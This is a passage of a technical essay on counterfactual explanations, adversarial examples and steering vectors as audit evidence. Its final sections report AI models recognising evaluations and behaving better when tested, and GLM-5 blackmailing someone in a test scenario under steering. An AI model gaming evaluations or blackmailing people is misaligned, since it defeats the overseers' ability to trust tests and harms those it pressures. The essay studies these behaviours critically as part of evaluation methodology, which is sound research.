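*Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) shows that a standard counterfactual method and two well-known attacks can all reduce to this formula. In the two-number classifier s = x₁ + 40x₂, the typical positive input (1, 0.1) scores 5. The nearest input with a score of 0 lowers x₁ by 0.003 and x₂ by 0.125. An attacker would call this change a successful perturbation, and it is also a correct explanation, because the classifier would have been undecided if x₂ had been −0.025.

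Pawelczyk and colleagues also compared the methods on tables of personal data, including income records and bail decisions. They ranked the inputs by how much each method changed them. When a counterfactual method and an attack searched in the same way, their rankings correlated at 0.90 to 1.00. When one followed the gradient and the other searched only among realistic records, the correlations were 0.63 to 0.86. Every pair contained one explanation method and one attack, so the difference came from how the methods searched rather than from their purpose.

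### Attempts to tell them apart

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, who proposed counterfactual explanations for automated decisions, saw two differences between such explanations and adversarial attacks. Attacks usually make tiny changes to many inputs, whereas a good explanation changes only a few, and attacked images do not come from a "possible world". Browne and Swift reject both distinctions. Attackers can often fool a classifier by changing only one pixel, and that change explains nothing. People have also printed adversarial images, photographed them with poor cameras and fooled the network with the photos, so such images are clearly possible.

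Browne and Swift argue that the difference is what the inputs mean to the reader. An applicant understands "income", but nobody understands a building classification in terms of the redness of one pixel. This distinction depends on the input format and the audience, so it would stay the same with a different classifier. They suggest writing counterfactuals in terms of hidden units instead, such as "the network would have output 'car' if its hubcap neuron had been more active". That requires units with known meanings, which superposition makes hard to find.

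Freiesleben notes that meaningful inputs allow attacks too, as when a loan applicant gets approved by claiming to own two more pets. Freiesleben requires an adversarial example to be misclassified, whereas a counterfactual may be classified correctly or incorrectly. A perfect classifier would therefore have no adversarial examples, but it would still have counterfactuals, because every image of a 3 has a nearest image of a 9. A counterfactual must also be the closest input with a different output, while an adversarial example only has to be close enough.

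This is the best of the proposals because it doesn't depend on what anyone wants the altered input for. But it depends on who decides the correct label, and for images that is usually a person. Suppose we change the input (1, 0.1) to (1, −0.05), which the two-number classifier labels negative. Among ordinary inputs with x₁ = 1, 88 percent are positive, so a person who can see only x₁ will say the classifier is wrong. But among ordinary inputs with both of these values, 88 percent are negative. The altered input is therefore an adversarial example to that person, but a correctly classified counterfactual to someone who knows both numbers. Under Freiesleben's definitions, an input can also be both at once, so an auditor has no reason to discard a counterfactual because it is misclassified.

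Researchers who work with images mostly add a condition on how the picture looks. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) requires changes that people can understand. In *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, Väth, Frühwald and colleagues (2023) require a realistic example of the target class, and use a committee of other classifiers trained on the same data as a cheap substitute for human judges. Like Crawford and colleagues' seed ensemble, such a committee can accept an invisible perturbation if the perturbation transfers to its members.

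Requiring comprehensible changes is a preference about images. It is sensible if a doctor has to read the explanation, but it rules out in advance any explanation that consists of a non-robust feature.

### Why ascent on robust models draws objects

Robust models need no such condition. In 2019, Tsipras and colleagues noticed that the input gradients of robust classifiers match what people see in the image, as recounted in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023). Researchers now call such gradients perceptually aligned. The same year, Santurkar and colleagues generated recognisable pictures by repeatedly following the gradients of a robust network trained only to classify. In their 2020 work on explainability, Augustin and colleagues treated robustness as a requirement for making counterfactuals directly in pixels. They preferred this to using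 a generative model because they wanted the classifier itself to learn which changes are meaningful.

Srinivas and colleagues explain the effect by treating natural images as a thin sheet, as the dimpled manifold model does. At any image, the gradient g has a part along the sheet and a part g_off perpendicular to it, so the perpendicular share is

‖g_off‖² / ‖g‖².

If the gradient's part along the sheet has length 3 and its perpendicular part has length 1, the perpendicular share of the squared length is one tenth. They prove that for small random noise, this share also equals the mean squared change in output from the noise's perpendicular part, divided by the mean squared change from all of the noise. A model's gradients lie along the sheet exactly when steps off the sheet have little effect on its output.

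Robust training favours this outcome even though its penalty treats all directions alike. The classes differ along the sheet, so making the model less sensitive in those directions eventually lowers accuracy, whereas sensitivity in perpendicular directions can be reduced without lowering accuracy on the training images. Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with three robustness methods and found the same sequence each time. With little robustness training, the networks were more sensitive to noise off the sheet than along it. As the training strength increased, sensitivity off the sheet fell first, and accuracy dropped steeply only when sensitivity along the sheet began to fall too. The gradients looked most like natural image structure at an intermediate strength and became less legible beyond it.

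They also argue that the best possible classifier has perceptually aligned gradients. The two-number example suggests a limit to this claim, because its best classifier has the gradient (1, 40), which lies almost entirely along a feature representing an invisible pattern. If we add noise with standard deviation 0.5 to both numbers, the best weights become 1/1.25 = 0.8 and 0.1/0.2525 ≈ 0.4, and the faint feature loses almost all its influence. Srinivas and colleagues measured alignment on CIFAR-10 by comparing gradients with those of a diffusion model at a noise level of 0.5. The diffusion model's gradients may have lost faint evidence in the same way, so a classifier's gradient could score well partly because it leaves such evidence out.

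### Legibility borrowed from a second model

Most classifiers an auditor meets are standard models. Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues tried to get readable counterfactuals from them with a diffusion model (*Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, 2022). They add noise to the original photograph for only half the usual number of steps, which preserves its layout, and the diffusion model then removes the noise step by step. At each of these removal steps, they use the classifier's gradient to push the image towards the target class, and they also pull it back towards the original.

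With a standard classifier, this still failed. The images hardly changed, and the changes resembled adversarial perturbations, although the diffusion model was there to keep the result realistic. Augustin and colleagues therefore brought in a robust classifier. If its gradient points more than 30 degrees away from the standard classifier's gradient, they replace it with the direction

cos 30° · v + sin 30° · r,

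where v is the standard gradient scaled to length 1, and r is the part of the robust gradient perpendicular to v, also scaled to length 1. The new direction is less than 90 degrees from v, so a small enough step along it raises the standard model's probability for the target class. The results are striking. In one example, a chimpanzee turns into an orangutan that a standard ConvNeXt classifier accepts with 99 percent confidence.

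But r is perpendicular to the audited model's gradient, so a small step along r leaves that model's output unchanged. At the start of the process, the whole rise in probability comes from v, which produced no visible change when Augustin and colleagues used it alone. The visible orangutan appears only once the robust model contributes. Over many steps, the two contributions become harder to separate because the gradients change direction as the image changes, and a standard classifier may well label the finished image "orangutan" because of how it looks. An auditor could test for this by running the process with only the robust model's gradient and giving the result to the audited model. If the audited model also labels that image "orangutan", it is responding to something visible in the picture.

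Väth and colleagues ran the method on seven classifiers, including one with random weights. It moved between 84 and 99 percent of images to the target class for five trained classifiers, 45 percent for a sixth and none for the random network. The audited classifier's weights evidently affect whether the label flips. But a flip rate doesn't show which part of the change to the image caused the flip, so it can't establish that the classifier relied on the visible part.

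*Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* leaves the classifier's weights unchanged and puts a diffusion-based filter in front of it. Attacking the filter and classifier together produces meaningful changes, because the filter removes the kind of noise that would otherwise be enough to change the classification. Suppose a filter in front of the two-number classifier always sets x₂ to 0. The nearest counterfactual for (1, 0.1) is then (0, 0.1), which changes only the visible feature and is eight times as far away as the nearest counterfactual without the filter. The bare classifier gives (0, 0.1) a score of 4 and still calls it positive, so the explanation is true only of the filtered system.

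Not every filter will mislead this badly, and an auditor can detect the problem by running the image through the classifier without the filter. But passing that check is not enough, for the same reason that a flip rate isn't. Freiesleben warns that explanations computed on a surrogate can mislead if the surrogate isn't faithful to the model it stands in for. A robust model trained to ignore faint patterns is unfaithful on exactly the point in dispute.

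### Reading the network without the gradient

These methods get legible directions from other sources because a standard model's gradient is noisy. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025, revised 2026), Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń suspect that the gradient itself is the problem. They propose a different way of reading the same standard network, without a second model or retraining.

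In a ReLU network, a unit is open if its weighted sum is positive and otherwise closed, with an output of zero. For one particular image, the whole network therefore multiplies the image by a single matrix W(x), apart from added constants. Let u be a list that selects one output, with a 1 for the chosen class and 0 elsewhere. Leaving the constants aside, the class score is

u · W(x)x = ( W(x)ᵀu ) · x.

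The vector W(x)ᵀu is the *pullback* of u. Its entries are the weights the network applies to this image for this class, so it generalises the weight vector of a linear classifier.

The gradient also includes the effect of W(x) changing with x. Consider a SiLU unit, which outputs z · σ(z) for a smooth gate σ between 0 and 1. At z = −2 the gate is 0.12, so the pullback multiplies the signal by 0.12. The gradient adds the effect of the changing gate, which makes the multiplier −0.09. Raising z from −2 to −1.9 lowers the output from −0.238 to −0.247, as the gradient predicts. The pullback describes the weights in force at x, so it can differ from the effect of a small change in x.

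In a network with only ReLUs and max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small window, the pullback and the gradient are identical. Satkiewicz and colleagues therefore soften the gates, but only in the backward calculation, so the network's predictions stay the same. For a ReLU they replace the hard gate with

Φ(z/τ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and τ is 0.6. A unit at z = −0.3, which is closed in the forward pass, then transmits 31 percent of the backward signal, and one at z = 0.3 transmits 69 percent. Max-pooling normally sends the whole signal back to the winner. With their softened version, a window containing 1.0 and 0.7 sends 73 percent to the first and 27 percent to the second. Their rationale is that a gate near its threshold would often be open for slightly different inputs, so the soft gate approximates an average over nearby images. The approximation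 assumes that units vary independently.

To make a counterfactual, they follow the softened pullback ν for a few steps, recomputing it each time:

x_(k+1) = x_k + α · ν(x_k) / ‖ν(x_k)‖.

They use a step length α of 20 and normally five steps. With "ostrich" as the target and ten steps, necks, eyes and beaks appeared in photographs that contained no ostriches. Ordinary gradient ascent with the same settings mostly gave noise, so the size of the change can't explain the difference.

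### What the measurements compare

Satkiewicz and colleagues tested the idea on two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and VGG11, and on PVT, a vision transformer. They took four gradient-based explanation methods, replaced the gradient with the pullback, and scored both versions on 1,000 ImageNet images with five measures. The pullback did better in 46 of the 60 comparisons and the gradient in 7, while the other 7 were inconclusive. The intervals used for these counts aren't corrected for the number of comparisons.

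The pullback won all 24 comparisons on Infidelity (defined below) and on how well an explanation locates the right object in a mosaic. It won 11 of 12 on stability under small input changes, but only 11 of 24 on two measures that correlate the explanation with the effect of altering parts of the image.

Infidelity is the average of

( e · I − [ s(x) − s(x − I) ] )²,

where e is the explanation, I is a change to the image and s is the class score. It is low when the explanation predicts how much the score will move. The table gives the results for the two ascent methods. The last two columns show how strongly the explanation for the correct class correlates with the explanation for a random other class, so lower values mean more class-specific explanations.

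| Network | Infidelity, gradient | Infidelity, pullback | Overlap between classes, gradient | Overlap between classes, pullback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 29.5 | 5.4 | 0.002 | 0.212 |
| PVT | 4.5 | 1.6 | 0.006 | 0.121 |
| VGG11 | 18.5 | 5.6 | 0.001 | 0.136 |

The pullback reduced Infidelity by factors of 5.5, 2.8 and 3.3. But the test changes whole square patches of the image, while an adversarial attack changes every pixel slightly. A direction can be good at predicting one and poor at predicting the other. Take the function

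s = a + 0.1 · sin(100b)

at a = b = 0, where the gradient is (1, 10). If we move either input by 0.01, b changes the output about eight times as much as a does. If we move either by 1, a changes it by 1 and b by at most 0.1. The direction (1, 0) would therefore have much lower Infidelity under large changes, but an attacker limited to small ones would be right to use b. Both descriptions are true of the same function at different scales.

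### Does softening reveal features or smooth them?

The ostrich images are the best evidence that softening reveals something about the network. A preference for smooth images contains no information about beaks, and no generator or robust model was used, so the shapes must come from the standard network's weights. This is an advantage over the diffusion methods.

Softening can still change the proportions. It passes signal through units that were closed when the network made its decision, so the result partly describes a calculation the network didn't perform. Satkiewicz and colleagues' parameter tests gave mixed results. On ResNet-50, the one-step softened pullback had an Infidelity of 6.0 at the usual ReLU setting and 25.5 when they halved τ, compared with 83.3 for the plain gradient. Softening the ReLUs therefore made the explanation better at predicting the network's response to patches.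 Softening the pooling seems to smooth the explanation without improving its predictions. When they made the pooling nearly hard again on VGG11, Infidelity improved from 16.3 to 9.1, while instability rose from 0.21 to 0.56.

The overlap between classes is also ambiguous. Satkiewicz and colleagues suggest that gradient ascent reuses features that several classes share, which is plausible for animals with eyes and fur. But a method that emphasises smooth structure already in the photograph would produce the same overlap.

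PVT offers a somewhat cleaner test because its gates are already smooth and the researchers didn't soften them further. The pullback won 13 of 20 comparisons on PVT and lost 5. Leaving out the movement of the gates seems to help on its own, though less reliably than softening does in the convolutional networks.

Even if the gradient adds a good deal of noise, that noise can't account for all the evidence for non-robust features. In the fixed-label experiment, gradients produced the perturbations, but the evidence was a second network's accuracy on unaltered photographs. The pullback also doesn't always remove faint features. The two-number classifier is linear and has no gates to soften, so its pullback is the same as its gradient, (1, 40).

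The deciding measurement has to use the network's ordinary forward pass. An auditor could add the pullback and gradient directions for a class to the same photographs at equal lengths, and record the class score as the length grows from an invisible change to the size of natural variation. The auditor would then remove each direction's natural variation from photographs of that class, by setting the component along it to its average over all classes, and measure how much accuracy falls. If removing the pullback direction lowers accuracy more than removing a random smooth pattern with the same natural variation, the network uses what the pullback shows. If both lower accuracy by the same small amount, softening has mostly added smoothness. If removing the fine-grained gradient direction lowers accuracy, the legible pullback image has left out a feature the network uses.

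### What a finished counterfactual supports

A noisy counterfactual made by plain gradient ascent shows that a specific change to one image would alter the audited model's decision. The auditor can report that the decision is fragile at that image. Determining whether the noise contains a non-robust feature or exploits a bug requires a further test on ordinary images or on other networks.

The model may also use shape even when the counterfactual looks like noise. In the two-number example, the nearest counterfactual moves x₁ by only 0.003, although the classifier uses x₁ too. Searching for the smallest change favours features where a small change has a large effect on the output, so it understates the robust features. A legible counterfactual can similarly hide the fragile ones.

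A clear counterfactual image made by plain gradient ascent on a robust model is good evidence about that model. An image made with softened pullbacks shows that the audited network's weights contain the pattern, but not how much the network relies on it. If the auditor also used a diffusion model or a second classifier to make the image, the result is only a hypothesis about the audited model, and the image's clarity is not evidence for it.

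Legible counterfactuals also usually change more of the input than is needed to change the model's output. Freiesleben describes a loan explanation that changes the applicant's gender along with the factors that matter. This explanation isn't the closest alternative, so gender looks like a cause even if the model ignores it. Similarly, a diffusion-guided counterfactual might turn a diseased chest X-ray into a healthy one by removing a shadow from the lung and brightening the ribs. The auditor can return the ribs to their original brightness and check whether the classifier still outputs "healthy", then do the same test with the ribs brightened and the shadow restored. The auditor would need to repeat the shadow edit on many real X-rays, without the guidance that produced the first image, before reporting that the classifier relies on the shadow in general.

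## Steering vectors as evidence

An auditor who adds a steering vector to a language model's activations can interpret the vector only from its name, which comes from the prompts used to make it, and from the resulting change in the model's text. The auditor can't see what the edit means by looking at the activations, as they could with an X-ray from which someone has removed a shadow.

Calling a vector "the honesty direction" makes three separate claims:

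- Adding the vector makes the model behave more honestly.
- The model represents honesty along the vector, so honest and dishonest texts produce different activations there.
- The model uses that difference when it processes ordinary inputs.

A steering experiment tests only whether steering changes the model's behaviour. Testing the other two claims requires Harding's tests for information and use, run on texts that the model processes without steering.

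### Vectors from prompts and vectors from gradients

The usual recipe, contrastive activation addition, starts with n pairs of texts that differ in the concept, such as a true and a false answer to the same question. If h(x) is the list of activations at the last token of text x in a chosen layer, the vector is

v = (1/n) Σ [ h(x_i⁺) − h(x_i⁻) ].

While the model generates its reply, the experimenter adds c · v to the activations at each new token, where c sets the strength. The vector v also includes any other consistent difference between the two halves of the pairs.

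An experimenter can also find a steering vector by optimization. They choose a score s, such as the log-probability of an honest reply, and use its gradient to search for the vector v of limited length that most increases s(h + v), where h is the model's activation. This is projected gradient descent applied to activations instead of pixels. A contrast vector is fixed before anyone measures s, so the experiment can show that the vector doesn't work. An optimized vector raises s on the search prompts if any nearby direction does, so an auditor can't learn anything about the concept from its success on those prompts.

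The two methods can give very different vectors. For the classifier s = x₁ + 40x₂, the contrast vector points along the difference between the class means, (1, 0.1), while the optimized vector points along (1, 40). A step of length 1 raises the score by about 5 along the contrast vector and by about 40 along the optimized one. But only the contrast vector changes the two features in the proportions found in real data.

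Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) found in *STEERCHECK* that a mostly random vector with a small component along the gradient of a behaviour score can steer a model about as strongly as a concept vector. They tested a contrast vector meant to make the language model Qwen3-14B less sycophantic, that is, less ready to agree with a user who is wrong. Its cosine similarity with the gradient was only 0.15, and it moved the score by 4.23. They then mixed the gradient with random directions at right angles to it. A mixture with a similarity of 0.20 to the gradient moved the score by 4.27. Auditors therefore can't tell from the size of an effect whether a vector came from examples of a concept or from a little of the gradient plus noise.

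### Many vectors, one effect

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that behaviour can't single out one vector as the carrier of a concept. For small strengths α, the steered logits are approximately

o ≈ o₀ + α J v,

where o₀ are the unsteered logits and the matrix J records how each logit responds to each activation. If J v₀ = 0 for some vector v₀, then J(v + v₀) = J v, and the two vectors v and v + v₀ have the same effect. For example, if the output depends on only the first two of three activations, (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 5) act identically although they are 79 degrees apart.

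The proof works only if such a v₀ exists. A language model has far more logits than activations in a layer, so J could have full rank, in which case every change in the activations would alter some logit. Venkatesh and Kurapath rely on an approximate version, in which most directions have almost no effect on the logits. To support it, they counted the directions along which activations vary noticeably over 200 prompts. They found 57 to 63 out of 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B and 116 to 139 out of 2,048 in Qwen2.5-3B, and they treat the rest as inert.

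That count is based on where activations vary, but the image findings show that a network can be extremely sensitive along directions where its inputs hardly vary. With one activation vector per prompt, 200 prompts also couldn't reveal more than 199 directions of variation. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they haven't verified that the low-variance directions are the ones J ignores.

The paper's own measurements suggest that the orthogonal vectors it treats as inert are not, because an inert vector would hardly move the model's next-token logits. Steering Qwen towards formality moved its logits by a distance of 43.7, and adding an orthogonal vector of the same length moved them another 40.9. Across five traits, the orthogonal vectors moved the logits 85 to 105 percent as far as steering did on Qwen, and 54 to 84 percent as far on Llama.

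Venkatesh and Kurapath report that replacing the steering vector with a random one moved the logits even further, by 57.8 in the formality case. But replacement removes the steering vector's effect and adds the random vector's. If the two effects are at right angles, we would expect a distance of √(43.7² + 40.9²) ≈ 59.9, close to the measured 57.8. The result is what we would expect if random vectors disturb the logits about as much as the steering vector does.

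The behavioural tests used automatic classifiers to score formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. Venkatesh and Kurapath compared steering with v to steering with v plus a random orthogonal vector, and reported Cohen's d, the difference in average score divided by the standard deviation. They treated the two as equivalent when d was below 0.2.

| Vectors compared with v | Average size of d, by trait and model |
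|---|---|
| v plus each of 10 random orthogonal vectors | 0.06 to 0.19 |
| v plus each of 50 random orthogonal vectors | 0.08 to 0.29 |
| Main direction of variation in the same activations | 0.01 to 0.25 |

These small differences mean little unless v itself changes the trait. Suppose steering raises the average formality score from 0.50 to 0.52, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The effect of steering is then d = 0.1, so not steering would count as equivalent to v. Venkatesh and Kurapath plot the scores against steering strength and write that steering reliably works, but they don't report an effect size for v compared with no steering.

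One of their results suggests that some of the vectors were weak. On Llama, the two sentiment vectors pointed in partly opposite directions (cosine similarity −0.54), yet their effects differed by only 0.19. It would be surprising if both raised sentiment strongly, so a more likely explanation is that neither had much effect. In another test, the effects of v and of v plus an orthogonal vector differed by about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to high variance in the classifier scores, but higher variance increases the standard deviation in the denominator of d, which should make d smaller.

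*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) provides better evidence that several vectors can steer the same behaviour. Braun used seven types of prompt to make vectors for 36 behaviours of Llama 2. The vectors from different prompt types pointed in distinct directions but performed similarly overall, and they tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours.

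Non-uniqueness is a limited problem, because steering vectors with the same effect under the linear approximation share a component that auditors can investigate. This component lies in the row space of J, and the vectors differ only in directions that J maps to zero. An auditor therefore shouldn't read meaning into each coordinate of v, or conclude from a low cosine similarity that two vectors represent different concepts.

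### Detectors that push the wrong way

A vector can represent a concept well and still have the opposite of the intended effect when used for steering. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, found such vectors in attention heads, the parts of a transformer layer that move information between tokens. For each head, they computed a contrast vector and its AUC, the probability that a text with the concept scores higher along the vector than a text without it. They then steered the heads with high AUCs one at a time.

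An *inverted-steering vector* has a high AUC but suppresses the concept when added and promotes it when subtracted. Torop and colleagues collected 45 of them, three for each combination of three models and five concepts, including refusal and wealth-seeking. They picked the strongest cases on one set of prompts and measured them again on another. A vector for wealth-seeking in Qwen 2.5 14B had an AUC of 0.97, yet the model chose wealth-seeking answers less and less often as the steering strength rose. Because they picked the strongest cases, the 45 vectors show that inversion occurs in many settings but not how common it is.

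A small example shows how this can happen in a model that works perfectly. Let the class y be +1 or −1, and let two heads compute

a = y + n and b = y/2 + n,

where n is noise that both heads share. The model outputs a − b = y/2, which always has the correct sign. If n has a standard deviation of 0.5, b alone has the correct sign 84 percent of the time, so it is a decent detector of the class. But raising b lowers the output, because the model uses b to cancel the noise in a. An auditor who saw only the steering result might decide that b has the wrong label, or that the model doesn't represent the class there. Both conclusions would be false.

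Torop and colleagues don't establish the mechanism in real models, but they found a trace of it in later heads. For a later head with its own contrast vector, they measured

κ = (average change in the head's score under steering) / (standard deviation of the score without steering).

Adding an ordinary steering vector usually raised the scores of later heads, as if the concept were present, while adding an inverted one usually lowered them. The average score across later heads distinguished inverted vectors from ordinary ones with 82 percent accuracy, before the model had written any text. Torop and colleagues used this average to flip the sign of some vectors in an established steering method, which improved steering in 27 of 30 experiments.

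They tried steering strengths up to 200 in both directions and discarded those that degraded the model's answers. A strength of 1 adds the average difference in activations between texts with and without the concept, so some of the inverted effects may come from activations far outside the ordinary range. Those effects would be weak evidence of how the model processes real text.

### Random directions are a weak control

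Researchers often try to show that a steering vector is special by comparing it with random vectors of equal length. Luo and colleagues point out that vectors of equal length can disturb the model by very different amounts. They also explain that in a space with thousands of dimensions, a random vector is almost at right angles to any given vector, so outperforming it is weak evidence that the steering vector is special.

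To equalise the disturbance, they measured how far steering shifts the model's predictions on unrelated prompts, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence κ between the steered and unsteered probabilities (a different quantity from the κ above). For small interventions, the change in the behaviour score is about

Δs ≈ √(2κ) · (v · ∇s) / √(vᵀ F v),

where the matrix F measures how much the predictions respond to a change in each direction. Once κ is the same for every vector, differences in Δs reflect how well each one targets the behaviour. Luo and colleagues set each vector's strength to give a κ of about 0.1, without looking at its effect on sycophancy.

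They compared their anti-sycophancy vector with 960 others. A third were random vectors, and another third were random combinations of the eight main directions of variation in the activations. For the rest, they rebuilt the vector from its 128 pairs but randomly flipped the signs of the pairs' differences. This keeps the same data and method but is meant to remove the concept. The original vector's effect was 4.23.

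| Comparison vectors (320 of each) | 95th percentile of effect | Stronger than the original | Cosine with the original above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 | 0% |
| Main directions of variation | 3.84 | 0 | 7.8% |
| Random signs | 4.12 | 4 | 25.3% |

Purely random vectors had 26.5 percent of the original vector's effect on average. Vectors with a cosine of about 0.3 to the original, which puts them more than 70 degrees away from it, had 73 percent of its effect, and those with a cosine of about 0.7 had 91 percent. Beating random vectors therefore shows that the original vector is more effective than an arbitrary one, but a wide range of other vectors would pass the same test.

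Among the vectors with random signs, the rank correlation between effect and alignment with the original was 0.94. Luo and colleagues calculated this after the planned analysis, for one behaviour in one layer of one model. The correlation is high partly because about half of these vectors point away from the original and tend to reduce the score. It was 0.84 among combinations of the main directions and 0.16 among random vectors, whose alignment hardly varies.

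The sign-flipping control has a weakness of its own. If every pair had the same difference, flipping signs at random would give either the original vector or its exact opposite, and the control would still contain the concept. Luo and colleagues measure this leakage with

A = rms(d_i · u) / rms(‖d_i‖),

where d_i is the difference for pair i, u is the original vector scaled to length 1, and rms is the root mean square. If every difference has length 5 and a component of 3 along u, A is 0.6, and the flipped vectors' cosines with the original spread with a standard deviation of about 0.6. Using more pairs doesn't reduce it. All four flipped vectors that outperformed the original had cosines above 0.8 with it, so their success is weak evidence that the original isn't specific to the concept.

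The vector failed by the rules that Luo and colleagues had fixed in advance. Its average effect beat the random vectors and the main directions but not the sign-flipped ones. It also moved the score the wrong way by 1.5 or more on at least seven of the 128 test items. The test can be passed, since vectors that make a model continue in French passed it in both models the team tried.

A further experiment applied the anti-sycophancy recipe to new pairs and tested the resulting vectors on 64 facts, each once with a user who was wrong and once with a user who was right. In both Qwen and a second model, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, steering raised both scores for the correct answer when the user was wrong. It also lowered them when the user was right in three of the four model-score combinations. This pattern suggests that the recipe produces a vector for contradicting the user. The positive reply in the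 pairs always began with "No" and the negative one with "Yes", so the pairs are as consistent with disagreement as with accuracy.

The results differed again when people rated the models' written replies. Steering made DeepSeek state the correct fact 17 percentage points more often to users who were wrong, and not clearly less often to users who were right, while Qwen hardly changed. So the right name for a vector can depend on how the auditor measures its effect.

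Luo and colleagues recommend six checks:

1. Fix the unrelated prompts and the permitted disturbance κ before looking at any effect.
2. Set every vector's strength from those prompts alone, for controls as well as for the vector under test.
3. Plot effect against alignment with the original vector.
4. If a control reuses the same pairs, report A and the spread of its cosines.
5. Test separately for a change in score, an advantage over controls, a reversed effect when subtracting the vector, and a change in actual answers.
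6. Before reporting that a vector failed, plant vectors of known alignment and confirm that the test can detect them.

### When steering works and when it fails

A contrast vector is an estimate whose quality depends partly on the data used to compute it. Braun found that steering was more reliable when the activation differences from separate pairs pointed in similar directions, and when texts with and without the behaviour were well separated along the vector.

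In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) tested several such measures on six models and 38 datasets. They define steerability as how steeply the model's preference for the target answer rises with steering strength. The best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the mean difference divided by the total variance within the two groups of texts. Its correlation with steerability was 0.76.

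They then created artificial activations from overlapping features, where they knew the concept's true direction. The signal-to-noise ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the contrast vector matched that direction, and almost no correlation with the maximum overlap between features. If real models behave similarly, steering often fails because the pairs are too noisy to recover the concept's direction, so a failure is only weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

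The sign-flipping control discriminates least where steering is most reliable. When the pairs agree closely, steering tends to work, but A is also high, so the flipped vectors keep much of the original vector.

A concept can also be present in a form that a contrast vector can't use. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) applied a model's final output step to the activations of earlier layers and counted how often this gave the correct next word. Each concept's highest accuracy at any layer predicted how well steering would work, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 across 24 simple concepts in five models. Concepts such as continents scored well and were easy to steer, while the odd/even distinction for numbers scored close to zero and hardly responded to steering.

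Billa also trained a small nonlinear network to correct the activations before the output step. In layer 15 of Gemma-2-2B, the corrected activations gave the right word more than 70 percent of the time for all five main types of task, from arithmetic to geography, while the uncorrected ones never did. Steering in the middle layers had little or no effect. The trained network may work out some answers itself, so the 70 percent could overstate what the model had represented by layer 15. Still, auditors commonly steer in the middle layer, and seeing no change there is weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

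### Steering against evaluation awareness

Anthropic uses steering in its pre-release audits to address evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. A model that behaves well only because it has noticed the test may behave differently in real use. The auditors try to suppress this recognition and check whether the model still behaves well.

Anthropic reported in its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the model became more aware of evaluations during the later stages of training. Sparse-autoencoder features related to evaluation also became more active, including one labelled "AI safety". The researchers steered along these features and along vectors made from contrasting prompts, such as one introducing a real scenario and one introducing a fictional scenario. The model then said less often that it was being tested, and in some cases it gave more misaligned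 responses.

Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned being in a test about as often as Sonnet 4.5. Steering lowered Opus 4.5's rate too, but had little effect on how often it misbehaved. Anthropic had stopped training on artificial temptations that resembled its own tests, which may have made the model's good behaviour depend less on recognising a test. Or steering may have stopped the model from mentioning the test but not from recognising it. The rate of mentions isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic steered at all layers at once.

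If steering increases misbehaviour, the auditor still has to rule out that any equally strong disturbance would have done the same. The UK AI Security Institute's Model Transparency Team examined this problem when it repeated the method on GLM-5, a model with public weights, in a scenario where the model has an opportunity to blackmail someone. The team used Anthropic's contrasting prompts and added controls from unrelated pairs, such as "She placed the book on the bottom shelf" and the same sentence with "top shelf".

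The bookshelf vector changed the blackmail rate about as much as a vector meant to suppress evaluation awareness, Smith reports in *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated summary of the institute's post. Steering towards "bottom shelf" typically led to blackmail. Steering towards "top shelf" led to no blackmail, and the model often said it was in an evaluation. The effects also did not rise steadily with steering strength. Smith gives no rates, so the size of these effects is hard to judge.

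The result counts against using one or two unrelated vectors as a neutral baseline. An unrelated vector that happens to have a large effect can hide a real effect of the evaluation vector, and one with a small effect can make an ordinary disturbance look special. Comparing the evaluation vector with many controls would be more informative. If it had more effect than 99 of 100 vectors from unrelated sentence pairs, that would show its effect is unusual, which a comparison with one bookshelf vector can't do. Those controls should also disturb unrelated prompts by the same amount, as in Luo and colleagues' design.

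The bookshelf result doesn't show that evaluation awareness is irrelevant to blackmail. Steering one way along the bookshelf vector produced more talk of evaluation and less blackmail than steering the other way. We would expect this if recognising the test restrains the model and the vector happens to affect recognition. The same pattern would also arise if the vector changed something else that influences both, such as how carefully the model considers the request. The institute's team still thinks Anthropic's experiments probably reveal real gaming of evaluations, according to Smith, but wants more work before anyone relies on them.

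The team also tried vectors meant to change what the model thinks a test is for, such as capability instead of safety. Early results suggested that these worked at least as well as trying to suppress the model's awareness of being tested. Researchers can also train a model to behave differently in tests and in deployment, so that they know what steering should reveal. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* trained a model to follow a harmless habit of writing Python code differently during evaluations, and found that a steering vector could make the model act during a test as it would in deployment.

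### Steering to measure bias

Bias audits use steering to ask whether a decision depends on a concept that should be irrelevant. Cyberey and colleagues built four such tasks, including credit scoring and criminal verdicts. They removed explicit mentions of gender or race from the text and changed the concept inside the model instead. Their intervention has two steps,

h′ = (h − ρ v̂) + λ v,

where ρ is the input's own component along the vector relative to neutral text, v̂ is v scaled to length 1, and λ runs from −1 to 1. The subtraction moves every input to the same neutral point, and the addition moves it towards one end of the concept, such as masculine or feminine. The bias score is the slope of the model's output against λ.

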